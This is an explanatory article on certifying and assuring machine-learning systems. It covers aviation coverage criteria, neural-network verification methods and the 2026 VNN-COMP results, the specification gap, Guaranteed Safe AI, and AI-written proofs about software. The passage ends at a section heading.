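# Certification and assurance of machine-learning systems and their training data

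## What it means to certify or assure a learned system

Machine learning produces software by fitting a model to examples, rather than by having a person write out the rules as in conventional programming. Developers want to use such models in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a mistake can injure someone, so regulators and customers need grounds for trusting them. Assurance and certification can supply those grounds. Assurance means producing evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that a system is fit for its intended use. Certification is a formal statement, by the developer or by another body, that a system, dataset, person, organisation or process meets stated criteria. Either can exist without the other, since an engineering team may gather evidence for years without applying for a certificate, and a certifier may issue one on thin evidence.

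Certification and assurance are older than machine learning. Aviation authorities in particular have long approved software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Their methods developed around code that people write and others can read, so they fit trained models badly.

### A certificate for a road-sign classifier

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021; preprint 2019), a survey of assurance methods, uses the example of a classifier of British road signs for a self-driving car. The classifier takes in a camera image and returns a label, such as "give way" or "30 mph limit". If the developer wanted a certificate for this classifier, what would the certificate have to state?

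A certificate for a traffic-sign classifier would have to specify what it covers, which could be the file of trained parameters, the classifier together with its camera, the whole car, or the process by which the developer built the classifier. The choice matters because the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another, as Ashmore and colleagues point out. European law already covers a similar technology, intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit and helps the driver keep to it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the test procedures for approving these systems. For vehicles fitted with them, approval applies to a vehicle type, which the European Commission defines partly by how the speed-limit system performs on public roads in the EU.

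The certificate would also have to name the property it certifies. "Classifies signs correctly" is too vague, because a plain accuracy score gives a missed stop sign the same weight as a misread parking notice. The speed-assistance rules (European Commission, 2021) avoid some of this vagueness by attaching a catalogue of road signs for each country, with the speed in km/h that the system should report for each of six categories of vehicle.

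A system's operational domain is the range of circumstances and inputs in which it is meant to work. For the classifier, this would include British roads at night and in the rain. Ashmore and colleagues separate this domain from two other sources of input that an assessor might forget, failure elsewhere in the car and deliberate attack. In their example, a fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain, so a certificate that covers the fly may not cover the crack.

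Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish four roles. The applicant controls the object being certified and asks for the certificate, the assessor examines the object, the certifier issues the certificate, and the audience relies on the result. For example, a car maker might apply, a testing firm assess, and a government agency certify, all for the benefit of car buyers. Sometimes the applicant is also the certifier. Cihon and colleagues call this self-certification and note that it creates a conflict of interest, which audits and liability rules can sometimes reduce.

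Finally, the certificate would need to state a degree of confidence, because no test set contains every image the camera will take. How much confidence is justified depends on the evidence, which could be a proof that covers every image in a defined region, an error rate estimated from a million test images, or the judgement of an experienced reviewer. A "pass" alone doesn't show which of these the certifier had.

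Cihon and colleagues describe two ways in which such a certificate can mislead, and they call both "decoupling". The classifier may not meet the criteria it was certified as meeting. Or it may meet all of them while the roads become no safer, perhaps because the criteria concerned image contrast when the main problem was rain. Better assessment can fix only the first problem, because the second lies in the choice of criteria.

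### Verification, validation and the two meanings of "certificate"

Cihon and colleagues count self-certification as certification, but ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines the field's vocabulary, limits the term to attestation by a third party, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). IAF was the international association for the bodies that accredit certifiers. In the standard, a developer's own statement is a "declaration". A note in the standard, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, adds that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The wider usage is more convenient for machine learning, where developers often vouch for their own systems, provided one always checks who is making the statement.

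Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, sum it up in the question "are we building the system right?" Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system, fit the real need. If the requirements specify German signs but the car will drive in Leeds, a traffic-sign classifier could pass verification and fail validation. Confusingly, machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean repeatedly scoring a model on held-out data while they tune its training. The development team does this scoring as part of development, so it gives no independent view of whether the system meets its users' needs.

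A specification is a precise statement of the property to check. The EU's catalogue of signs is a partial specification. It fixes the right output once the system has identified the sign, but contains no rule for identifying a sign from a grid of pixels. Nobody knows how to write that rule, which is why developers use machine learning. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on deriving tests for neural networks from requirements, notes that high-dimensional inputs such as images make it hard to write formal specifications for learned components.

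The word "certificate" itself has a double life. In much of the technical literature it means a mathematical result about a model. Take a classifier *f*, an image *x* and a small distance ε. A typical result states that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

or in words, that no change to the image smaller than ε can change the label. The better name for this is a guarantee, since it holds with certainty under its stated assumptions and no institution has to vouch for it. But look at what it leaves out. The label *f*(*x*) could be wrong, in which case the guarantee says that the classifier is reliably wrong near *x*. The result covers one image and its neighbours. And ε measures distance between arrays of numbers, while the certifier cares about fog and dirt. As Ashmore and colleagues observe, drawing a region around a point does little to show which real-world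 disturbances the system can tolerate, or how likely they are. An institution could reasonably cite such guarantees as part of its evidence for a certificate. Somebody would still have to argue that the regions correspond to something on the road.

### How engineers assure ordinary safety-critical software

Knowing how conventional software is certified helps explain what goes wrong with learned systems. Aviation has the most fully documented method. Its software standard, DO-178C (the successor to DO-178B), sorts software into levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The closer the level is to A, the more objectives a developer must meet.

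In this method, engineers write high-level requirements for what the software should do, break them down into low-level requirements, and write code from those. At each step they keep trace links in both directions, so that a reviewer can go from any requirement to the code that implements it and from any piece of code back to the requirement behind it. They then write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and check that every requirement has tests.

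Tests of what the software should do may still miss something extra that it does. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage by running the requirements-based tests and recording which parts of the code they exercise. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that a shortfall in coverage points to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that the purpose of measuring coverage is to look for unintended functions. It is a check on the tests and the requirements, and writing extra tests merely to raise the coverage figure does not serve that purpose.

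How much coverage is enough depends on the level. Level C software needs statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show how weak this is with a two-line program:

- if *x* > 1 and *y* = 0, then divide *z* by *x*;
- if *z* = 2 or *y* > 1, then add 1 to *z*.

The single test *x* = 2, *y* = 0, *z* = 4 runs every statement, but it would still do so, and give the same answer, if the programmer had typed "or" for "and" in the first line. Level B therefore adds decision coverage, which requires each decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For "A or B", three tests are enough: A alone true, B alone true, and both false.

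A decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so testing them all can be impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues report airborne code with 36 or more conditions in a single expression. With 36 inputs, exhaustive testing at a hundred tests a second would take about 22 years. Modified condition/decision coverage can require as few as *n* + 1 tests, or 37 in this case. This is a reasonable compromise because the decisions in ordinary software determine its behaviour.

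### Why this fails for a trained network

A neural network's behaviour comes from the values of its weights, the numbers that the training algorithm adjusts until the outputs match the labels. The sign classifier's code consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers, add them up and pass the totals through a simple function, and it doesn't specify how to recognise a sign. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) divides the problems this creates for certification into a traceability issue and a coverage issue.

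Training breaks the traceability chain from requirement to code, because no engineer can point to the weights that implement "recognise a give-way sign". The training data fill that gap. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements" for the model, and they mean this literally. If the developer adds a thousand photographs of snow-covered signs and retrains the classifier, it will behave differently, although nobody has edited a requirement or a line of code. A reviewer who wants to know what the developer trained the network to do has to examine the photographs.

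The coverage issue is starker because every image passes through the same loops, so almost any test runs all the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage of a network. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the classifier useless but leave coverage at 100%, so meeting the coverage objective provides very little evidence that the classifier works.

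Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can use existing methods to meet every objective for Level D, which covers the least critical software. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the broken trace links don't prevent compliance. This approach is legitimate, but it works because Level D requires little.

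Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, aimed for Level C, the next level up, with a system that reads airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Their requirements for the dataset specified images from three named airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day and at distances of 10 to 16 metres. Tags on the image files linked each image to these requirements, which restores a form of traceability for the data. For redundancy, they used two networks of different design, trained by different people on images from different flight simulators. Both networks process the same scene, and a monitor suppresses the output unless they agree on the sign and roughly on its position. They argue that, with this arrangement, each network needs to reach only Level D.

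The weak point is the assumption that the two networks will not make the same mistake. The team set the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, which does not establish how often both networks would agree on a wrong answer. Both also learned from simulated scenes, so any feature of real runways that the simulators lack could mislead both. The work is a thoughtful case study and does not amount to approval by an aviation authority. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324, the standard that should eventually settle such questions for aviation, as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

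Researchers have also tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. Neuron coverage, proposed in 2017 with the tool DeepXplore, is the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a threshold. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes it as a variant of statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven neuron-coverage measures across 210 combinations of measure, model, dataset and test-set size, and concluded that they are not a good indicator of how many faults a test set finds.

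More refined measures also have problems. A leading one, Neural Coverage, scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs vary and vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. The measure's inventors had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

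These problems don't rule out a useful coverage measure for networks, but they suggest basing it on something outside the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes measuring coverage against a system's specifications and hazards, including its known failure modes and dangerous combinations of conditions. For the sign classifier, this would mean checking whether anyone had tested a half-hidden stop sign at dusk.

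### Four stages, fourteen properties

If the code cannot support the argument for assurance, the evidence has to come from the whole process of producing and deploying the model. Ashmore and colleagues divide this lifecycle into four stages: collecting and preparing data, training a model on it, verifying the model with data kept apart from training, and integrating the model into a working system. If a model fails verification, its developers return to training or to the data, and a deployed system collects new data that can be used to develop the next version.

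For each stage the survey names the properties that its output should have.

| Stage | Takes in | Passes on | Property | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Requirements for the model | A dataset for training and tuning, and a separate one for verification | Relevant | The data match the intended operational domain: British signs, not German ones |
| | | | Complete | Samples cover the input domain, with suitable combinations of features |
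| | | | Balanced | Classes and other features occur in suitable proportions |
| | | | Accurate | Measurements and labels reflect the real domain |
| Model learning | The training dataset | A trained model and a report of its shortfalls | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter in the deployed system |
| | | | Robust | It copes with conditions unlike its training data, such as flooded roads or a failed sensor |
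| | | | Reusable | The model, or part of it, can serve in another system |
| | | | Interpretable | People can analyse its outputs and the decisions that follow from them |
| Model verification | The trained model and the verification dataset | A verified model and the verification result | Comprehensive | Checks cover all requirements, operating conditions and earlier properties |
| | | | Contextually relevant | Checks correspond to real conditions, such as weather rather than image contrast |
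| | | | Comprehensible | Users of the results can understand them, including their limits |
| Model deployment | The verified model, its evidence and knowledge of the wider system | The model at work inside that system | Fit-for-purpose | The model suits this particular system and use |
| | | | Tolerable | The wider system can withstand an occasional wrong output |
| | | | Adaptable | Developers can change the model safely after release |

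Tolerability is a departure from the ordinary treatment of software. It means accepting that the model will sometimes be wrong and relying partly on the system around it to handle the errors. A car might check the speed limit reported by its classifier against a map and slow down when the two disagree. *Implementing requirements using ML*, a practical guide for engineers by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, uses the word "tolerated" for this property, which is perhaps clearer.

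The properties can also conflict. A simpler model may be easier to interpret but less accurate, and Ashmore and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the engineer, who must justify them for the case at hand. Their survey lists 35 open challenges: 11 in data management, 10 in model learning, 8 in verification and 6 in deployment. They range from detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data, to noticing in time that a system's inputs have drifted from its training data. The survey also found that most verification methods used testing, and that the few formal methods were largely for neural networks and did little to connect their results to real conditions.

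### Which evidence answers which question

No single kind of evidence fills in every line of the road-sign certificate. Each is good for a particular question.

- Mathematical proof: does a stated property hold for every input in a defined region?
- Statistical guarantees: how often will a property hold, if new inputs resemble the sample?
- Testing and operating experience: how often does the system fail, and how sure can anyone be of that rate?
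- Inspection of datasets: do the images and labels represent the roads where the car will drive?
- Checks on the origin of data: has someone tampered with the training set, and did the developer really train the model on it?
- Engineering standards and assurance cases, the structured arguments that tie evidence to a claim: did the developer work soundly, and does the evidence support the conclusion?
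- Records from deployed systems: does the approval still hold after the roads, or the model, have changed?
- Studies of certification schemes: do certified products and organisations actually differ from uncertified ones?
- Outside reviews of general-purpose models: what can independent experts establish about a system with no single intended use?

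## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

Engineers can test a road-sign classifier on a million photographs and still miss an image that fools it. A proof can cover every image in a defined region. Such proofs are possible because a trained network has fixed weights and computes its output from any input by simple arithmetic. Researchers call the search for these proofs neural network verification.

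### How a proof works

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the output. For the sign classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most ε at each pixel. The condition might be that "give way" scores higher than any other label. A verification tool may prove that the condition holds throughout the region, or it may find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the condition. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

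Most of the steps inside a network are weighted sums, which are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the functions applied to those sums. The most common one in this research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

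Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that someone wants a proof that *y* is never negative.

The quickest method computes a range for each part separately. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU does too. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts *y* in [−1, 2], which is correct but doesn't prove that *y* is at least 0. The lower bound is loose because *y* could equal −1 only if the first ReLU were 0 and the second were 1 for the same inputs. This is impossible because the first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

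A better method keeps track of how each part depends on the inputs. The first sum is never negative, so the first ReLU simply equals *x*₁ + *x*₂. The second ReLU bends at 0, but between −1 and 1 it never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Putting that line in its place gives

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = *x*₁/2 + 3*x*₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

The bound has improved from −1 to −1/2 and still falls short. The remaining step is to split the problem at the point where the second ReLU bends:

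- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the second ReLU equals 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at least 0.

Every input falls under one case or the other, so the property holds everywhere in the region. If the claim had been that *y* is at least 0.1, the same analysis would have found a counterexample, because *y* = 0 when both inputs are 0.

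Modern tools follow this pattern on a much larger scale. They bound the output, split wherever the bound is too loose, and bound each case again, a procedure called branch and bound. Each extra split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, so a practical tool has to settle most of the ReLUs without splitting them.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

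*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an influential early tool, did this by postponing the splitting. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The tool looks for a counterexample. For the tiny network above, it would add the constraint *y* < 0 and search for inputs that satisfy all the constraints. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the property.

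*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a later paper on image-processing networks, describes the search. The algorithm temporarily allows the recorded input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent (an input of 3 with an output of 0, for example) and repairs these mismatches as it proceeds. It splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary, and often no split is needed. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this made it possible to handle networks ten times larger than before.

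Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and finding one would also give fast methods for many other problems that people believe to be hard. The problem is this hard because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and consider the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*". It fails only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. The expression ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network can add up one such ReLU for each clause, with a few more to rule out fractional inputs. The total can then be 0 exactly when all the clauses can be true together, and deciding whether they can is a classic hard problem.

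NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and the networks people want to check in practice may be easier. One example is the original case study, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype from 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, passes them through 300 ReLUs, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property Katz and colleagues checked is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.

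Ten such properties, applied to the 45 networks, yield 186 queries that researchers still use as a benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. The tools proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. The counterexamples may be as valuable as the proofs, because each is a specific encounter between two aircraft that an engineer can examine.

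### What the tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Its main track included 24 of those benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks.

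The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of those queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined linear bounds, like those in the worked example, with branch and bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, still settled 46%.

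The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins RUL | Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
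| ViT | Classify images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| MetaRoom | Recognise indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | Recognise German road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sort images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

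The winner's 94% depends on which queries the organisers included. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without that benchmark the winner's share falls to 91%. But the designers of several image benchmarks removed the queries that a simple method could prove, which makes those benchmarks harder than a random sample would be.

Size alone doesn't determine difficulty either. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed to settle 77 of the 200 queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these transformers to two or three layers, and the simplified networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters. For networks too large for exact methods,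 randomized smoothing offers a weaker guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the 2026 benchmarks used image classifiers trained this way. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, the standard version labelled 57% of unaltered images correctly. Researchers could prove for only 35% of images that the label was correct and would stay correct under every permitted change, a measure called "certified accuracy". With a smaller permitted change of 2/255, the figures were 84% and 66%. A developer who wants strong proofs may therefore end up with a classifier too inaccurate to use.

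The traffic-sign results are directly relevant to the road-sign certificate. Two of the three networks in that benchmark recognise more than 95% of German test signs, and the third recognises about 82%. The benchmark tests whether each network's classification of three photographs stays the same when every pixel can change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units, which gives 45 properties to prove. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. High accuracy evidently didn't make these networks stable under such changes. But the networks are an unusual type designed for cheap hardware, and nine photographs are a small sample, so other sign classifiers might do better.

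### Wrong answers

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property true. The mathematics behind the leading tools is sound, but their code can have bugs. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 wrong answers, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool with a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

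These counts probably miss some errors, because a false "holds" is hard to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. For most queries, the organisers don't know the right answer in advance either. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, or the other tool gets the points.

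On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but the scores alone can't establish whether its result is correct. The benchmark's designers had screened out most queries with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" could also have received full marks. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

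Another entry, SobolBox, looks for violations without attempting a proof. It samples many points in the input region, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. SobolBox still tied for first place on a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing controllers, where it reported "holds" for 59 properties that other tools proved. Those answers were correct, but SobolBox alone would not have given a certifier a proof.

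One remedy is to test the tools on problems with known answers. The benchmark SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. α,β-CROWN made its only error there, and NeuralSAT made eight. A stronger remedy would be for tools to write out full proofs that a separate, simpler program could check. Researchers have begun to build this, and the organisers hope eventually to require it. Until then, a certifier who relies on a verification result is also relying on the tool's code, and would be wise to run a second tool with a different design.

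### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the machine that runs the network. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, while computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

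The two expressions are equal in ordinary mathematics. A proof that the first always equals 1 would be valid, but the computer would still output 0. Networks seldom contain numbers as awkward as these, but they add up thousands of terms, and a different chip or software library may add them in a different order.

To allow for rounding, earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the query's constraints to within a small tolerance. This changed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both answers would count as correct.

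For 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the region. They ran the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program to check whether the output broke the condition. If the output fell short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a rival that had answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but an input very close to the boundary could still fall on the other side on another machine.

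A certifier should ask for proof that "give way" beats every other label by a comfortable margin, because small rounding errors could invalidate a proof with a very narrow one. The certifier should also ask whether the tool accounts for its own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that theirs does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Fog, dirt and the specification gap

Even with perfect tools and proofs that allow for rounding, the proved property might not be the one that matters. Most image benchmarks let each pixel change only by a small amount, such as 3%. Fog lightens thousands of pixels by far more than that, and a sticker or a splash of mud changes a few pixels completely. An image of a sign obscured in any of these ways would usually fall far outside the set of images the proof covers. This mismatch between what someone can specify and what the user needs is called the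 specification gap.

The gap is narrower when the inputs are physical quantities. In ACAS Xu, a region such as "the other aircraft is at least this far away" directly describes real encounters. The networks in the Collins RUL benchmark, which an aerospace company contributed, use sensor data to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Their specifications include monotonicity, which limits how the estimate may change when the readings shift in a given direction. An engineer can judge whether such a requirement makes sense. Seven tools settled all 62 queries in the benchmark.

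Researchers have tried to describe realistic changes to images in a form that verification tools can use. MetaRoom starts from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room and calculates how the picture changes when the camera moves. The leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a camera shakes on a moving robot.

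Another approach attaches a second network that generates the images. One benchmark joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a network that has learned to slant them. Each query is a test of whether the classifier stays correct for every slant within a certain range. Six tools settled all 72 queries, proving that it does in 64. Researchers could try the same with a network that adds fog to images of road signs. The proof would cover all the fog that this network can generate, and somebody would have to show by other means that real fog looks like that.

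The problem is more acute for language. The safeNLP benchmark covers recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and recognising medical questions that might call for caution. To define each property, the designers rewrote a sentence in many ways, for example by changing characters or words. They used an existing language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The tools then checked whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties, but these are points in the box and may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. A proof may also fail to cover a new paraphrase, which might fall outside the box. Nor does the proof cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is by far the larger network.

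*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a verified property of a model is useful only when someone connects it to the whole system's requirements. It therefore recommends concentrating proofs on parts of the system that engineers can specify. In one such design, a learned controller drives while a monitor watches for danger and, if necessary, hands over to a simpler controller. Engineers then need proofs about the simpler controller and the switching rule, which are much easier to get. The design still relies on the monitor noticing the danger, so it works best when the monitor has its own source of information, such as a map of speed limits.

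### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious response is to include a model of the outside world in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that give every AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each design has a world model, which describes the system's environment and how the system's actions affect it, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

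For a self-driving car, the specification could require the car to stay within the speed limit. The world model would have to cover the roads, the weather and the camera. A misread sign would then count against the system only if it led the car to speed, which is closer to what a regulator cares about than whether small pixel changes alter a label. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme.

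Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson, in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that a proof gives certainty about symbols but cannot establish that the physical world matches them. Dickson also doubted that anyone could build adequate models for the threats that most worry people, such as an AI system helping to create a dangerous pathogen. Proving that a molecule is harmless would require an extremely detailed model of the human body and measurements that nobody knows how to take.

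The framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues partly answers this, because it doesn't require a complete model of the world, only one with enough detail for the specification and the intended use. Where feasible, the model should allow for more than can really happen. For example, if nobody knows how slippery a road will be, the model can include every possibility from dry tarmac to ice. A proof that covers them all also covers the real road, so nobody has to measure it. The framework also allows limits on probability in place of certainty.

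This reply is persuasive for roads and aircraft, where engineers know the physics well enough to set sensible limits. But cautious limits can be too wide to prove anything, as the range [−1, 2] was for the network with two ReLUs, even though it was valid. A world model that allows other drivers to do anything will include crashes that no car could avoid, so no car could pass. For biology or human society, limits that are both safe and narrow enough to be useful seem a long way off, so Dickson's objection largely stands there.

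### AI-written proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about conventional software, meanwhile, now take much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries, with the AI model Claude doing most of the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the past, when such proofs took experts years. In the process, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

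The project built on fuzz testing, in which a program runs a library on many unusual inputs to find ones that make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs, the proofs show that no input smaller than 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzz testing might try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. The proofs assume a simplified model of Linux running on RISC-V, a family of processors that is easier to describe mathematically than the x86 chips in most servers. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a machine-checked proof that covers an entire x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic and Theorem, that team works on the compiled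 program, so the proof does not rely on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a language model's mistakes matter less when it writes proofs, because a separate program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, and the model then tries again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP, was also built with Claude, in two months, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. But no independent program has checked its verdicts step by step, so the case for trusting it rests on its record.

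Checking a proof doesn't establish that the theorem was worth proving. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec*, a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and choosing these well becomes the hard part as proofs get easier to produce. For example, an image library could satisfy the modest specification "never crashes" and still decode every picture incorrectly.

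That limitation is more severe for a learned model. A developer could prove that the ordinary code running a sign classifier never crashes and multiplies the right numbers in the right order. Both statements would remain true if someone replaced the trained weights with random ones, and the code coverage figures would also stay the same. "Never crashes" is easy to specify because it doesn't depend on what the program is for. Making proofs easier to produce does not supply the missing specification for "recognises a give-way sign". For the same reason, Claude's proofs about 123 libraries are no evidence of how Claude itself will behave. A proof about code also cannot show which data a developer used to train a model, which is what cryptographic proofs of training aim to show.

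Software proofs could, however, help to account for the difference between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Suppose a verification tool proves, in exact arithmetic, that "give way" outscores every other label by at least 0.01 throughout a region, and a software proof shows that rounding on the car's chip never shifts any score by more than 0.001. Rounding can then narrow the lead by at most 0.002, so the car's computer will return "give way" for every image in the region.

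## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

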